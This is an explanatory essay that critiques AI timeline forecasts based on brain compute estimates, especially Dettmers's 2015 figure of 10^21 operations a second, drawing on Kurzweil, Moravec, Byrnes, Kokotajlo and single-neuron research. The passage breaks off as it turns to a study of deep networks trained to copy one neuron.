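# Long-timeline AI forecasts that rested on the complexity of biological neurons

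## How facts about neurons become a date for human-level AI

Biological neurons are far more complicated than the units of artificial neural networks, and some researchers have concluded from this that human-level AI is many decades or centuries away, or impossible. Human-level AI means a system that matches people across most intellectual work, although definitions vary. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, argued in a 2015 blog post that the brain performs about 10^21 operations a second. He concluded that a technological singularity, meaning runaway growth of machine intelligence past the human level, was unlikely in this century. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis holds that no computer can reproduce the brain.

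Dettmers was arguing against much earlier dates, like those that the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published. All three made a brain compute estimate (the speed a computer would need to match what a human brain does), then extended the historical growth in computer speed until it reached that estimate. They disagreed mostly about the estimate, which depends on what one thinks a neuron does.

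### Neurons, synapses and artificial units

A neuron is a cell that passes signals to other cells. Its inputs arrive mostly on its dendrites, which are branches that spread from the cell body. When enough positive charge builds up at the cell body, the neuron usually fires, sending an electrical pulse called a spike down a fibre called the axon. The axon's endings reach the dendrites of other neurons, and the junction between an ending and the next neuron is called a synapse. The signal crosses the synapse in chemical form. The axon ending releases molecules that cross a tiny gap and bind to receptors on the next neuron, and the receptors open channels that let charged particles in.

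Dettmers says the adult brain has 86 billion neurons, a figure he calls well known. Estimates of the number of synapses vary much more. Moravec and Kurzweil both used about 100 trillion, while Dettmers used 10 trillion. His lower total is hard to reconcile with his own statement that most neurons in the cerebrum have 5,000 to 15,000 synapses each. The cerebrum holds about a quarter of all neurons, so at that rate it alone would have more than 100 trillion synapses.

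A unit in an artificial neural network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple function (often one that turns negative totals into zero) and passes on the result. Each weight corresponds to the strength of a synapse. The unit has no equivalent of a dendrite, because all the inputs go straight into one sum.

Dendrites can process input before it reaches the cell body. A strong enough input can set off a dendritic spike, an electrical event that is separate from the neuron's output spike and can amplify signals in neighbouring branches. For this reason, Dettmers likened a neuron to a small convolutional network rather than to a single unit in one. Convolutional networks are artificial networks built to recognise images. Over minutes to hours, proteins inside the neuron also adjust its synapses, and its genes control which proteins it makes.

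The optimists knew that neurons were complicated. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) attributed most of that complexity to keeping the cell alive and only the remainder to handling information. Much of the later disagreement is about how large that remainder is.

The usual unit for these estimates is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, put a V100 graphics processor, which cost roughly $10,000, at about 10^14 FLOP/s, and Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with a budget of about $1 billion, at 4 × 10^17. Older texts count instructions or "calculations" per second, but the mismatch rarely matters because the estimates differ by factors of thousands. A more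 serious limitation, which Carlsmith points out, is that FLOP/s leaves out memory and the speed at which data moves, and a processor does no useful work while it waits for data.

### The simple estimate and the early dates

The estimate that Dettmers attacked is a single multiplication. In Kurzweil's version of 2001:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 synapses per neuron × 200 signals per second = 2 × 10^16 operations per second

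The estimate counts each signal at each synapse as one operation and ignores whatever happens in the dendrites. Its inputs are crude, but their errors partly cancel, because 200 signals a second is close to a typical neuron's top speed and well above its average, while 1,000 synapses per neuron is low. Kurzweil himself called the result conservatively high.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book, gives two figures: 10^16 calculations a second for a functional simulation of all the brain's regions, and about 10^19 for a simulation that captures the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection. The larger figure allows a thousand calculations for each signal at a synapse. Kurzweil based his dates on the smaller one. Showing that neurons are complex therefore does not by itself undermine his forecast, because he had already allowed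 for some of that complexity and decided that AI could do without it.

To turn such a figure into a date, a forecaster needs a doubling time for computing performance. If the estimate rises by a factor k, the date moves later by the doubling time multiplied by log₂ k. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which take ten years if performance doubles every year, as Kurzweil believed it was doing around 2001, and twenty years if it doubles every two. He could therefore say that errors of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by relatively few years.

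*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, without counting synapses. Moravec started with the retina because robot-vision programs already did something similar. The retina makes about a million edge and motion detections, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain should take about 10^14 instructions a second.

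Moravec's total allows 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate a neuron. He was estimating the computation needed by efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Carlsmith gives estimates like Moravec's less weight than estimates built up from the brain's mechanisms, partly because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and partly because nobody is sure how much computation it takes to replicate everything the retina does. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells suggest higher figures.

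Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, left a candid history of how his own figures and dates had moved:

| Estimate | Operations a second | Basis | Date for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10^12 | Switching operations in the brain, compared with circuits | About ten years, given an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10^13 | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
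| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Retina, scaled up by volume | Cheap machines in the 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | Neurons × synapses × firing rate | $1,000 of computing around 2023 |

Moravec's colleagues in the 1970s thought his figure of 10^12 was horribly pessimistic. John McCarthy, his adviser and one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec's dates then slipped, largely because nobody funded the Apollo-style project and for years AI laboratories kept using machines that ran about a million instructions a second.

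These dates are for hardware, and neither man thought hardware alone would be enough. Kurzweil called it a necessary but not sufficient condition and expected the software to come from scanning brains and copying their design. He gave a later date for machine intelligence itself. He expected a machine to pass a Turing test, which requires it to pass for a person in conversation, by 2029, according to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his 2005 argument by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected machines running 100 trillion instructions a second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, decades after he expected hardware of that speed to be cheap. Still, he wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that growth in computing power set the pace of progress in AI, which made the estimate of the brain's computing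 power a natural target for critics.

### From complex neurons to a distant date

Critics have drawn late dates from the complexity of neurons in three ways.

One argument is about hardware. If a neuron does thousands of times more work than the simple estimate assumes, a computer must be thousands of times faster, and machines that fast will arrive later. Dettmers's post is the fullest example. The argument works only if an AI system must carry out the neuron's operations, or at least as many operations of its own. Dettmers called his figure a lower bound and listed a dozen processes he had left out, but it is a lower bound on what the brain does, and AI could need less. Carlsmith notes that methods based on the brain can show that some amount of computation is enough, but that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way.

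Another argument holds that the science needed to build a mind is a long way off, because neuroscientists do not know how the brain learns and find new machinery inside the cell every decade. Dettmers also used this argument, and called it arrogant to expect people who do not know the brain's algorithms to come up with better ones. The argument assumes that engineers must understand the brain before they can match it. Machine learning casts doubt on that assumption because training, as Carlsmith describes it, turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. An engineer can train a network to do a task without knowing how people do it, or even how the finished network does it.

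The most radical argument gives no date. Nicolelis argues that something in the brain is non-computable, meaning that no step-by-step procedure could reproduce it, however much time and memory it had. If so, faster computers and better neuroscience will not help us reproduce it on a computer. This implies a limit on AI only if the non-computable part produces the intelligent behaviour and nothing computable could produce the same behaviour.

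All three arguments assume, without saying so, that AI must do what neurons do in order to achieve what brains achieve. This may be true, but evidence about neurons cannot establish it, because it is a claim about other ways of being intelligent.

### Birds and aircraft

Flight is the standard example of a machine matching an animal's ability without copying its mechanism. The argument is that a description of a bird's flight needs every detail, while an aircraft's flight can be described quite simply in terms of the flow of air around a wing, so AI need not be as complicated as a brain. Dettmers knew this argument and credited a version of it to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning.

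The most developed form of the argument appears in Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, published in January 2021 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Kokotajlo imagined a sceptic of the late 1800s listing everything that engineers did not understand about birds, including how they soar without flapping, how they steer, and how air moves between their feathers. The list was accurate but did not help predict when aircraft would arrive. Kokotajlo and a research assistant collected data on historical engines and found that powered flight came at about the time when engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle.

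Kokotajlo's main argument does not depend on flight. Suppose that a simple network ten times the size of a human brain, with ten times the training, would be enough for transformative AI, his target, which is broader than human-level AI because sufficiently powerful research tools would also count. Kokotajlo argues that the brain would look no different in that world. A brain ten times larger would burn ten times the energy, hamper movement and make birth harder, and a childhood ten times longer would leave more time for fatal accidents and attacks by predators. Evolution would favour intricate, efficient designs whether or not a simple, wasteful one would also work. If the brain would be complex either way, its complexity is almost no evidence about how hard AI is to build.

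Dettmers's best argument for the hidden premise was that animals have almost exactly as many neurons as their diet can support. He inferred that evolution has probably optimised brains exhaustively for the calories available, and that a simpler design is unlikely to do as well. This is a good reason to think that the brain's complexity is useful, but a poor one to think that a machine needs the same complexity, because a data centre is not limited to the energy an animal can get from food.

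Kokotajlo thought an appeal to the brain could succeed only if it showed that AI needs some property of the brain and that engineers will not find that property soon after their networks reach the necessary size and training time. His example was learning from little data. One could argue that an AI system cannot run a company or design chips unless it learns as quickly as people do, and that larger networks improve too slowly to close the gap. He thought this was a good argument but was not yet persuaded by it.

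Kokotajlo himself called the analogy with flight weak evidence and wanted a study of other inventions with a counterpart in nature. Fusion power may be a counterexample, since stars prove that fusion works but better magnets have still not produced a commercial power station. *Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* objects that the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds and built simple models of lift from what they saw. On this account, aircraft inventors copied the wing without the feathers, and ignorance of biology could have hindered them. Kokotajlo replied that such insight determined who invented the aeroplane but not the decade in which it was invented.

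Dettmers conceded in 2015 that the aircraft argument held some truth and that AI need not copy every detail of the brain. For him the main question was which details could be left out. If a neuron closely resembles a convolutional network, he asked, what justifies simplifying it further? The question is fair, and Kokotajlo's essay does not settle it. Kokotajlo wrote of networks "as big as" a brain, deliberately left the measure of size vague, and accepted that the milestone might be further off than it seemed. Someone who puts the brain's computation at 10^21 operations a second could accept everything he wrote about birds and still forecast a late date.

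However, experiments can show where the line falls. Dettmers objected that nobody could ever disprove the claim that better algorithms than the brain's exist. He is right, because one can always keep looking for them. But his own claim is that human-level AI needs computation on the scale he estimated for the brain, and a machine that did the same work with far less would refute it.

### What the forecasts were about, and how to score them

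How much neurons matter depends on what an author was forecasting. Human-level AI requires only a certain level of performance, and any mechanism that achieves it will do. Whole brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer, so by definition it must reproduce every process that affects how that brain behaves. If dendritic spikes change what a neuron does, an emulation has to include them or something equivalent. Uploading is emulation meant to preserve a person, so the copy must also carry over that individual's memories and character. Philosophers disagree on whether even a perfect copy would be the same person. Kurzweil's two figures from 2005 reflect a similar distinction, with 10^16 for doing what the brain's regions do and 10^19 for following its neurons. An author can therefore be right that emulation is remote but wrong about AI, and some move from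 one claim to the other within a page.

A fair test of a forecast uses the target its author named, as the author defined it. A forecast has failed if its date has passed without the event, or if something has happened that the author said would not happen by then. It is failing if its date is still ahead but events have shown a step in its reasoning to be wrong, or have come so close to the outcome it ruled out that only a reversal could make it right. It is unresolved if its date is still ahead and the evidence is mixed, or if its target is too vague to tell whether a system has met it. It is untestable if no result could count against it, as when its defender responds to every new achievement by saying that the machine does not really think.

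## The 2015 calculation that gave the brain 10^21 operations a second

Dettmers's late dates, which run from 2037 to beyond 2100, all depend on his estimate of the brain's computing power. Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, put it at 1.075 × 10^21 operations a second, more than 50,000 times Kurzweil's 2001 figure. He kept Kurzweil's method of multiplying neurons, synapses and signals per second, but added factors for what happens inside the dendrites and how long its effects last. These factors multiply the total by 6,250. Most of the remaining gap comes from his higher count of synapses per neuron.

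### A neuron as a small convolutional network

Dettmers started from the linear-nonlinear-Poisson cascade, or LNP model, which predicts when a neuron will fire from the signals it receives. The linear part is a weighted sum of recent inputs. The nonlinear part turns that sum into a firing rate of zero or more, and the Poisson part randomly determines, based on that rate, whether the neuron fires at a given moment. In the extended version Dettmers used, each dendrite computes a weighted sum and applies its own nonlinear function, and the cell body then does the same with the results. He wrote that other models would also have been suitable and that he chose this one mainly because it is so close to deep learning, so the close resemblance he went on to describe is partly a result of that choice.

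A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels under them and adds up the products, so a filter for vertical edges can find them anywhere in the picture. Dettmers matched the parts of a neuron to the parts of such a network:

| In the neuron | In the network |
|---|---|
| Molecules released at a synapse, and the receptors that catch them | Weights in a fully connected layer, where every input reaches every unit |
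| Charge spreading through the dendrites | Convolution |
| Dendritic spike | Max-pooling |
| Turning accumulated charge into a firing rate | Rectified linear function, which replaces negative totals with zero |
| Chance failure to fire | Dropout, which switches units off at random during training |

The spread of charge through a dendrite is mathematically a convolution, because charge that enters at any point moves to neighbouring points according to the same fixed rule.

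Max-pooling takes a small patch of a filter's outputs and keeps only the largest, so the network responds in much the same way when an object shifts by a few pixels or turns slightly. Dettmers compared this to a dendritic spike, which amplifies the signals in neighbouring branches and brings them closer to the level of the strongest one. He admitted that the match is loose, since the spike does not overwrite the neighbouring signals. He also claimed that the two have similar functions, because dendritic spikes in the visual system are sensitive to an object's orientation. But pooling makes a network less sensitive to orientation, so this finding fits a filter better than pooling.

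For the Poisson step, Dettmers gave the example of a neuron that has enough charge to fire but waits a random number of cycles first, half a cycle on average. It fires immediately about 61% of the time. Dropout, pooling and the rectified linear function all require very little computation, and the size of the estimate comes from the convolution.

### The numbers he put in

A direct convolution multiplies every input value by every weight in the filter, so an input of N × M values and a filter of n × m weights require about N × M × n × m multiplications. Dettmers treated the synapses as the input and the dendritic branches as the filter. He also gave both a time dimension, because charge lingers in a neuron until pumps remove it.

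Dettmers based the number of time steps on data about how quickly people see. People unconsciously take in some information from an image in about 20 milliseconds, and on average they need 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably. At 30 frames a second, the rate of ordinary video, 80 to 200 milliseconds is 2.4 to 6 frames, and he chose 5. He acknowledged that no single value makes sense biologically. Recognising an object also involves a long chain of neurons, so the time it takes is weak evidence about how long an input persists in any one of them.

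He then worked out dimensions for two types of cell in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Granule cells are tiny and make up more than half of all the neurons in the brain. They send their signals to Purkinje cells, which are far rarer and have enormous dendritic trees. The last two rows of this table come from multiplying out his dimensions at 200 updates a second:

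| | Granule cells | Purkinje cells |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | 50 billion | 100 million |
| Input | 15 synapses × 5 time steps | 100,000 synapses × 5 time steps |
| Filter | 3 branches × 4 dendrites × 5 time steps | 10 branches × 1,000 dendrites × 5 time steps |
| Operations per cell per update | 4,500 | 2.5 × 10^10 |
| Operations a second, all cells | 4.5 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^20 |

For the whole brain he used an average neuron. He published his general formula as an image, and by July 2021 a reader was complaining that the post's image links were broken. The multiplication can still be reconstructed, because a reader, Takayuki Muranushi, wrote it out in the comments. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on “The Singularity is Nowhere Near”*, later explained the same factors one at a time:

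86 billion neurons × 200 updates a second × (10,000 synapses × 5 time steps) × (50 dendrites × 5 branches × 5 time steps) = 1.075 × 10^21 operations a second

The product matches Dettmers's figure to the last digit, so he almost certainly used these factors. They give each neuron 62.5 million operations per update, or 12.5 billion a second.

### Where the operations come from

The formula applies an average of 10,000 synapses and 250 branches to all 86 billion neurons, but most of the neurons Dettmers described are unlike this average. He gives granule cells 15 inputs and a dozen branches, so the formula assigns each one about 14,000 times as many operations as his own figures for that cell would.

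The averages also imply 860 trillion synapses and 4.3 trillion dendrites, far above his listed totals of 10 trillion and 300 billion. Spreading his listed totals evenly over 86 billion neurons lowers the formula's answer to about 9 × 10^17, more than a thousand times lower. On his own assumptions, however, that figure is too low. The cells with the most synapses also have the most dendrites, and because the formula multiplies the two counts, an even spread understates the total.

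Counting the two cerebellar cell types separately avoids the problem with averages but creates another, because it attributes 5 × 10^20 operations a second to the Purkinje cells, which are only about 0.1% of the brain's neurons. That is about half of his headline figure and 11,000 times the contribution of all the granule cells combined.

Dettmers wrote that the cerebellum carries out almost all of the brain's computation, while the cerebrum carries out almost all of its important functions and is the main driver of intelligence. He thought the cerebellum also contributes to intelligence, and linked changes in its front part to swings of up to 30 points in non-verbal IQ. But if nearly all the operations take place outside the cerebrum, a total for the whole brain is a poor guide to how many operations intelligence requires, and a separate figure for the cerebrum would be more useful.

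With a quarter of the neurons and 10,000 synapses on each, the middle of Dettmers's range, the formula gives about 2.7 × 10^20 operations a second for the cerebrum alone. Better cell counts would therefore not reduce the estimate much. The estimate is so large because the formula multiplies synapses by branches, and that step drew the most serious criticism.

### Synapses multiplied by branches

Multiplying the number of pixels by the number of filter weights is right for an image, because the network slides the filter over the whole picture and applies every weight to every pixel. A synapse, however, sits at a fixed place on one branch of a dendrite. The signal it receives acts directly on that place and can influence other branches only through the charge that spreads from there.

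A reader who signed himself Herbert made this objection in the comments, asking why Dettmers had multiplied a Purkinje cell's 100,000 inputs by its 10,000 branches. A simulation could add up the inputs where they arrive and then calculate, once per time step, how their combined charge spreads. The inputs would take about 100,000 operations and the branches about 10,000, so the dendrites would hardly affect the total. Herbert pointed out that the estimate would then depend mainly on the number of synapses and the firing rate, and would be close to Kurzweil's. If one keeps Dettmers's five time steps for both parts, a Purkinje cell needs 550,000 operations per update instead of 25 billion, about 45,000 times fewer.

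Dettmers replied that the number of operations in a convolution is the product of all its dimensions. This is true of a direct convolution, but Herbert was asking whether a neuron performs one. Herbert answered that a rule for how charge spreads does not grow with the number of synapses, and that the natural way to represent the connections between branches is a table in which most entries are zero. Dettmers then agreed that this was a problem for his model, which he called "ugly", but defended it as the best way he knew to describe brains, deep learning and digital computers in the same terms. That may justify using convolution for a comparison, but it does not show that a simulation needs that many operations.

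Muranushi found a way to do the convolution itself in fewer operations. Dettmers had argued that convolving over two dimensions at once is the same as convolving over one and then the other, and he used this to combine branches and dendrites into a single filter. Muranushi replied that a computer could then store the result of the first convolution before performing the second, so a three by four filter takes 3 + 4 operations at each position instead of 3 × 4. Separating only the time steps reduced his version of the total to 4.4 × 10^19. Another reader, Daniel Smith, objected that the two procedures are equivalent only for separable filters. Dettmers thanked him for the correction and promised to revisit the mathematics. His justification for combining the dimensions therefore holds only if the filters are separable, which is also the condition for using Muranushi's faster method.

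Dettmers also knew of a way to model the spread of charge with much less computation. Brain simulations describe it with differential equations and solve them by Euler's method, which moves the state of the neuron forward in small steps. He called this method inaccurate but very efficient, and accurate enough to reproduce the activity of real neurons. He rejected it because he thought that one generally cannot learn parameters with it, and that a brain simulated that way would therefore form no meaningful memories. Convolution takes far more computation, but engineers know how to train convolutional networks. His objection to Euler's method is weak, since engineers also train recurrent networks, which carry a state forward one step at a time. Because he chose the method that takes more computation, he could not claim that his total was the minimum a simulation would need.

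### Byrnes's objections, term by term

Byrnes accepted the number of neurons, and 200 updates a second, or one every 5 milliseconds, seemed about right to him. He mentioned that AI Impacts put the average neuron at only 2,000 to 3,000 synapses, but he accepted Dettmers's figure of 10,000 as close enough. He objected to how Dettmers combined the remaining factors.

As Byrnes read it, the formula requires a separate operation for every possible combination of a synapse, a branch, one of the five latest time steps for the synapse and one of the five latest for the branch. Most of these combinations pair a synapse with a branch it isn't on, usually on a different dendrite. Byrnes thought a simulation could instead calculate the effect of each synapse, combine the effects along each branch, and pass only a summary to the rest of the cell, such as whether the dendrite is producing a spike. Simulating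 the cell body wouldn't require the details of each synapse on a distant dendrite. The number of operations would then grow with the number of synapses plus the number of branches.

He also rejected the 25 combinations of past time steps. A simulation can store a small set of numbers that describe the neuron's current state, such as the charge in each part of it, and update them with the new input at each step. These numbers carry the effects of past inputs, so the computer never has to go back over old inputs or compare them in pairs.

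Finally, Byrnes estimated that a program could reduce its computation by about a factor of ten by skipping inactive synapses. At a typical moment, most synapses have received no signal for hundreds of milliseconds.

Together, he reckoned, these changes cut the cost about 50,000-fold. He did not give a separate figure for each change, but one can work them out from Dettmers's inputs:

| Change, made in turn | Operations per neuron per update |
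|---|---|
| Dettmers's formula | 62,500,000 |
| Add synapses and branches instead of multiplying them | 256,250 |
| Keep a running state instead of combining past time steps | 10,250 |
| Skip the nine-tenths of synapses that are silent | 1,250 |

The first change alone accounts for a factor of about 240. Someone who rejected the other two changes would still have to explain why every pair of synapse and branch requires an operation, and Dettmers never gave a biological reason for it.

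Byrnes asked readers not to divide 10^21 by 50,000 and treat the result as his estimate of the compute needed to simulate a brain. He was only disputing one number, and for an estimate he deferred to Carlsmith's report, published by the funder now called Coefficient Giving, where estimates based on the brain's mechanisms range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The warning matters because the table counts only one operation for each active synapse and one for each branch, and a realistic simulation might need many more. But to get back to 62.5 million operations per update, each of the 10,000 synapses, including the silent ones, would have to account for about 6,000 operations. Neither Dettmers's formula nor Byrnes's reply establishes whether a synapse or a stretch of dendrite is that complicated. That would take laboratory work on dendrites.

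Byrnes warned in 2021 that he had never simulated a neuron. He also said that some of his points repeated readers' comments under Dettmers's post, so his agreement with Herbert is not fully independent support. In December 2025 he added a note saying that he had written the reply when he was just starting out in neuroscience and no longer endorsed many details of its opening section, on how much computation brain-like algorithms need. He stood by everything from the analysis of the 10^21 figure onwards, and was more confident in it than ever.

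### Firing rates

In 2015, a critic on a web forum separately objected to the factor of 200, arguing that neurons fire less than once a second on average, so the factor inflates the total at least 200-fold. Dettmers had described 200 signals a second as the average neuron's rate when he explained Kurzweil's method. Elsewhere in the post, he wrote that most neurons receive inputs and fire about 50 to 1,000 times a second.

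Byrnes instead read the 200 as the rate at which a simulation updates each neuron. A low firing rate then doesn't make 200 wrong, because a program may need to update a neuron's charge even when the neuron isn't firing. Low firing rates do mean that few synapses are active in any one update, but Byrnes had already allowed for that with his factor of ten. Applying both corrections in full would count the same inactivity twice.

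Dettmers came closest to answering in his replies to other readers. Witali Dunin-Barkowski pointed out that the estimate implies about 10^10 operations a second for every neuron, including the granule cells. A granule cell can fire up to 500 times a second but very rarely does. Dunin-Barkowski put its average at around 10 times a second and its synapses at about 500, which makes fewer than 10,000 operations a second. Dettmers's own dimensions for the cell give 900,000. Dettmers replied that these were "indeed some errors" and that he would fix them within days. He corrected a misprint in the number of synapses, which Dunin-Barkowski had also noticed, but the estimate in the post is still 1.075 × 10^21.

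When another reader argued that the brain never uses all its capacity at once, Dettmers answered that all its neurons are active over the course of a second, though not at the same instant. That would be true even if each neuron fired only once a second, so it does not support a rate of 200 times a second. He made a better point to Herbert, that dendrites process information even when they are not producing spikes. If so, a program cannot skip everything that looks silent, and Byrnes's factor of ten may be too large.

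The rate of 200 updates a second is also inconsistent with the five time steps. Dettmers took those steps from video frames of about 33 milliseconds each, so five of them cover about 167 milliseconds. At 200 updates a second, five steps cover only 25 milliseconds. There are two ways to make the figures agree, and the formula doesn't determine which is right. Updating 30 times a second would lower the estimate almost sevenfold. Keeping the 200 updates and using 33 steps to cover the whole period would raise it about 44-fold, because the formula counts the steps twice.

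### The processes he left out

Among the omitted processes that led Dettmers to call his figure a lower bound were:

- electrical signals that travel backwards from the cell body into the dendrites, which he thought might almost double the complexity on their own
- processing in the endings of the axon, and the release of several kinds of signalling molecule at once
- the shape of the dendritic tree, and processing in the dendritic spines, the small bumps on which synapses sit
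- electrical synapses, and synapses between one axon and another or between an axon and a cell body
- changes to proteins and genes set off by signalling molecules or by voltage
- glia, the brain's other main type of cell

Dettmers also left out learning, because nobody knew how the brain does it and so nobody could say how much computation it needs. He left out other processes because they were too complicated for a blog post, too specialised, or had too little evidence behind them to build a model. In November 2017 he was still calling the figure a lower bound.

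An estimate that omits some processes is a lower bound only if it does not overcount the ones it includes. If Herbert and Byrnes are right, Dettmers overcounted those by a factor of tens of thousands. Doubling the total to account for backward signals would hardly make up for that. For his figure to hold, the omitted processes would have to require tens of thousands of times as much computation as the electrical activity he set out to count, and he gave no numbers for them.

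A reader named Anton questioned whether the amount of computation a model needs measures anything about the thing it models. He wrote that simulating the electrons in a single transistor can take a huge amount of computation, but multiplying that amount by the number of transistors in a processor does not give the processor's computing power. Dettmers thought the point was "quite right" and replied that deep learning has the same problem, since one can often remove 90% of a network's parameters without losing anything. He thought the apparently useless processing might still matter, because a system may have to pass through many useless expressions of information to find the useful ones. This is possible, but the estimate then depends on a guess about how much useless processing an intelligent system needs, and a machine might need a different amount.

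Another reader, Rick, objected to Dettmers's comparison of neurons with convolutional networks. Rick wrote that neurons in the visual cortex specialise, so that one cell detects edges at a particular angle in a particular part of the scene. A neuron is therefore more like a single filter at one position than a whole network that applies many filters everywhere. Dettmers agreed that a single filter was the best interpretation and that this would change his estimate. He still thought he was right on the broader point that deep learning resembles the brain and that nobody could yet hope to build networks as capable.

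Byrnes answered the list of omissions by arguing that an intricate biological mechanism may be doing a simple job. Biology makes rhythms with tangled circuits of neurons that have baffled neuroscientists for generations, while a programmer can produce a regular rhythm with one line of code that calls a sine function. He added that people can learn rocket engineering, for which evolution cannot have prepared them, so the brain's learning algorithm must rely on very general assumptions and is probably not impossibly intricate. He offered both arguments as intuitions, without claiming they were rigorous. The point about rhythms bears directly on the 10^21 figure, but the point about learning is much less relevant because a short algorithm can still take an enormous amount of computation to run.

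A reader of Byrnes's reply pointed out that programmers can compute large convolutions with the fast Fourier transform, which gives the same result as the direct method in far fewer operations. For an input and a filter as large as those of Dettmers's Purkinje cell, it would reduce the number of operations more than a hundredfold. So even if neurons do perform the convolution he described, a computer could perform it with much less computation than he estimated. Another reader thought Dettmers's analysis would be a lot more reasonable if it were about whole brain emulation, but multiplying synapses by branches would overstate the computation needed for an emulation too.

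The brain's power consumption provides another check, one that does not depend on how neurons work. Dettmers told a reader that starting from the brain's 20 watts could give a very good estimate. Another reader, Dirk Bruere, made the calculation using Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. That limit is about 0.02 electronvolts, so the brain could erase at most around 10^22 bits a second. Bruere expected the true number to be several orders of magnitude lower because no real system is perfectly efficient.

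Dettmers's figure is below that ceiling, but at that rate the brain would have enough energy to erase only about six bits per operation. An ordinary computer multiplication, which turns two 32-bit numbers into one, discards more than that. The brain therefore cannot be performing 10^21 operations a second of the kind counted in an ordinary computer's FLOP/s. A computer might in principle still need that many to simulate the brain, since Landauer's limit does not restrict how inefficient a simulation can be.

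## What single-neuron research says about the size of that number

Dettmers expected neuroscience to push his estimate up. In 2015 he listed discoveries from the previous two years, including evidence that dendrites process information themselves, which he thought had raised the brain's estimated computing power "by many orders of magnitude". He also thought that knowledge in neuroscience was doubling about once a year, which would mean that Kurzweil had roughly a thousandth of that knowledge to work with in 2005. If a decade of discoveries had shown Kurzweil's estimate to be tens of thousands of times too low, another decade should have done something similar to Dettmers's. He did not make that forecast, but he told readers always to assume that the brain was more complex than his estimate implied. Neuroscientists have since learned a good deal about dendrites, so we can check whether the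 estimates went up.

### Dendritic spikes in living animals

Recording a dendritic spike is difficult because dendrites are thin. The experimenter has to attach a tiny clamp to one under a microscope, and Dettmers wrote that only a few teams in the world could do it. In 2013 Smith and colleagues managed it in the visual cortex of living mice. They recorded from pyramidal neurons, the most common type of neuron in the cortex, while showing the animals visual patterns. According to *Can NMDA Spikes Dictate Computations of Local Networks and Behavior?*, a 2019 review, the patterns set off spikes in the outermost dendrites of both awake and lightly anaesthetised mice, and these spikes helped tune each neuron to a particular orientation. Goetz, Groen and colleagues (2015) point out in *Synaptic input patterns triggering local dendritic spikes in vivo* that the spikes came at high frequency when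 the pattern had the neuron's preferred orientation, but not when it had others.

It mattered that the spikes also occur when an animal is seeing, because most earlier evidence had come from tissue in a dish, where dendrites might behave differently. Other neuroscientists were slower than Dettmers to draw conclusions. Four years later, *Dendritic Spikes in Sensory Perception* (Manita, Miyakawa and colleagues, 2017) still described the physiological relevance of dendritic spikes as unknown.

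The mouse experiment has little bearing on how large an estimate of brain compute should be. Units in the first layer of a trained convolutional network also often respond to edges at one angle, using only a weighted sum. Smith and colleagues helped explain how a neuron becomes selective, but they did not measure how many operations a machine would need to be equally selective.

### Exclusive-or in a human dendrite

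Exclusive-or, or XOR, is a logical function that returns yes if exactly one of its two inputs is on, and no if neither or both are. A single standard artificial unit cannot compute it, because if either input alone pushes the weighted sum over a threshold, both together push it further over. According to *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?*, a 2024 review, the earliest artificial networks could handle AND, OR and NOT but needed an extra layer for XOR.

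Gidon and colleagues (2020) found a way that a single human neuron could compute XOR. They recorded simultaneously from the cell body and main dendrite of human pyramidal neurons and found a calcium-driven dendritic spike that is largest when the input just reaches the threshold and shrinks as the input grows stronger. When they included this behaviour in a detailed computer model of the neuron, the dendrite responded to either of two inputs but not to both at once. They showed XOR only in the model and did not observe a neuron computing it. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, rat neurons of the same type lack the electrical current responsible for these spikes, and the human neurons have abilities like those of a multilayer network. *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*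 (2026) links the XOR result to the timing of the input.

XOR also takes little computation. A human dendrite can compute it and a single artificial unit cannot, but a few artificial units can. If x and y are each 0 or 1 and s is their sum, the answer is max(0, s) − 2 × max(0, s − 1), which takes six operations including the addition. Dettmers's formula gave each neuron 250 branches and 200 updates a second. If every branch in the brain computed XOR at every update, this would take about 2.6 × 10^16 operations a second, in addition to those needed to add up the synaptic input. Dettmers's total is about 40,000 times larger.

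### A deep network trained to copy one neuron

A study from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem offers better support for a figure like Dettmers's. Artificial units descend from a 1950s model of the neuron, and neuroscientists had long known that real neurons were more complex. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London tried to find out how much more complex by looking for the size of artificial network needed to copy one neuron. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) describes their work.

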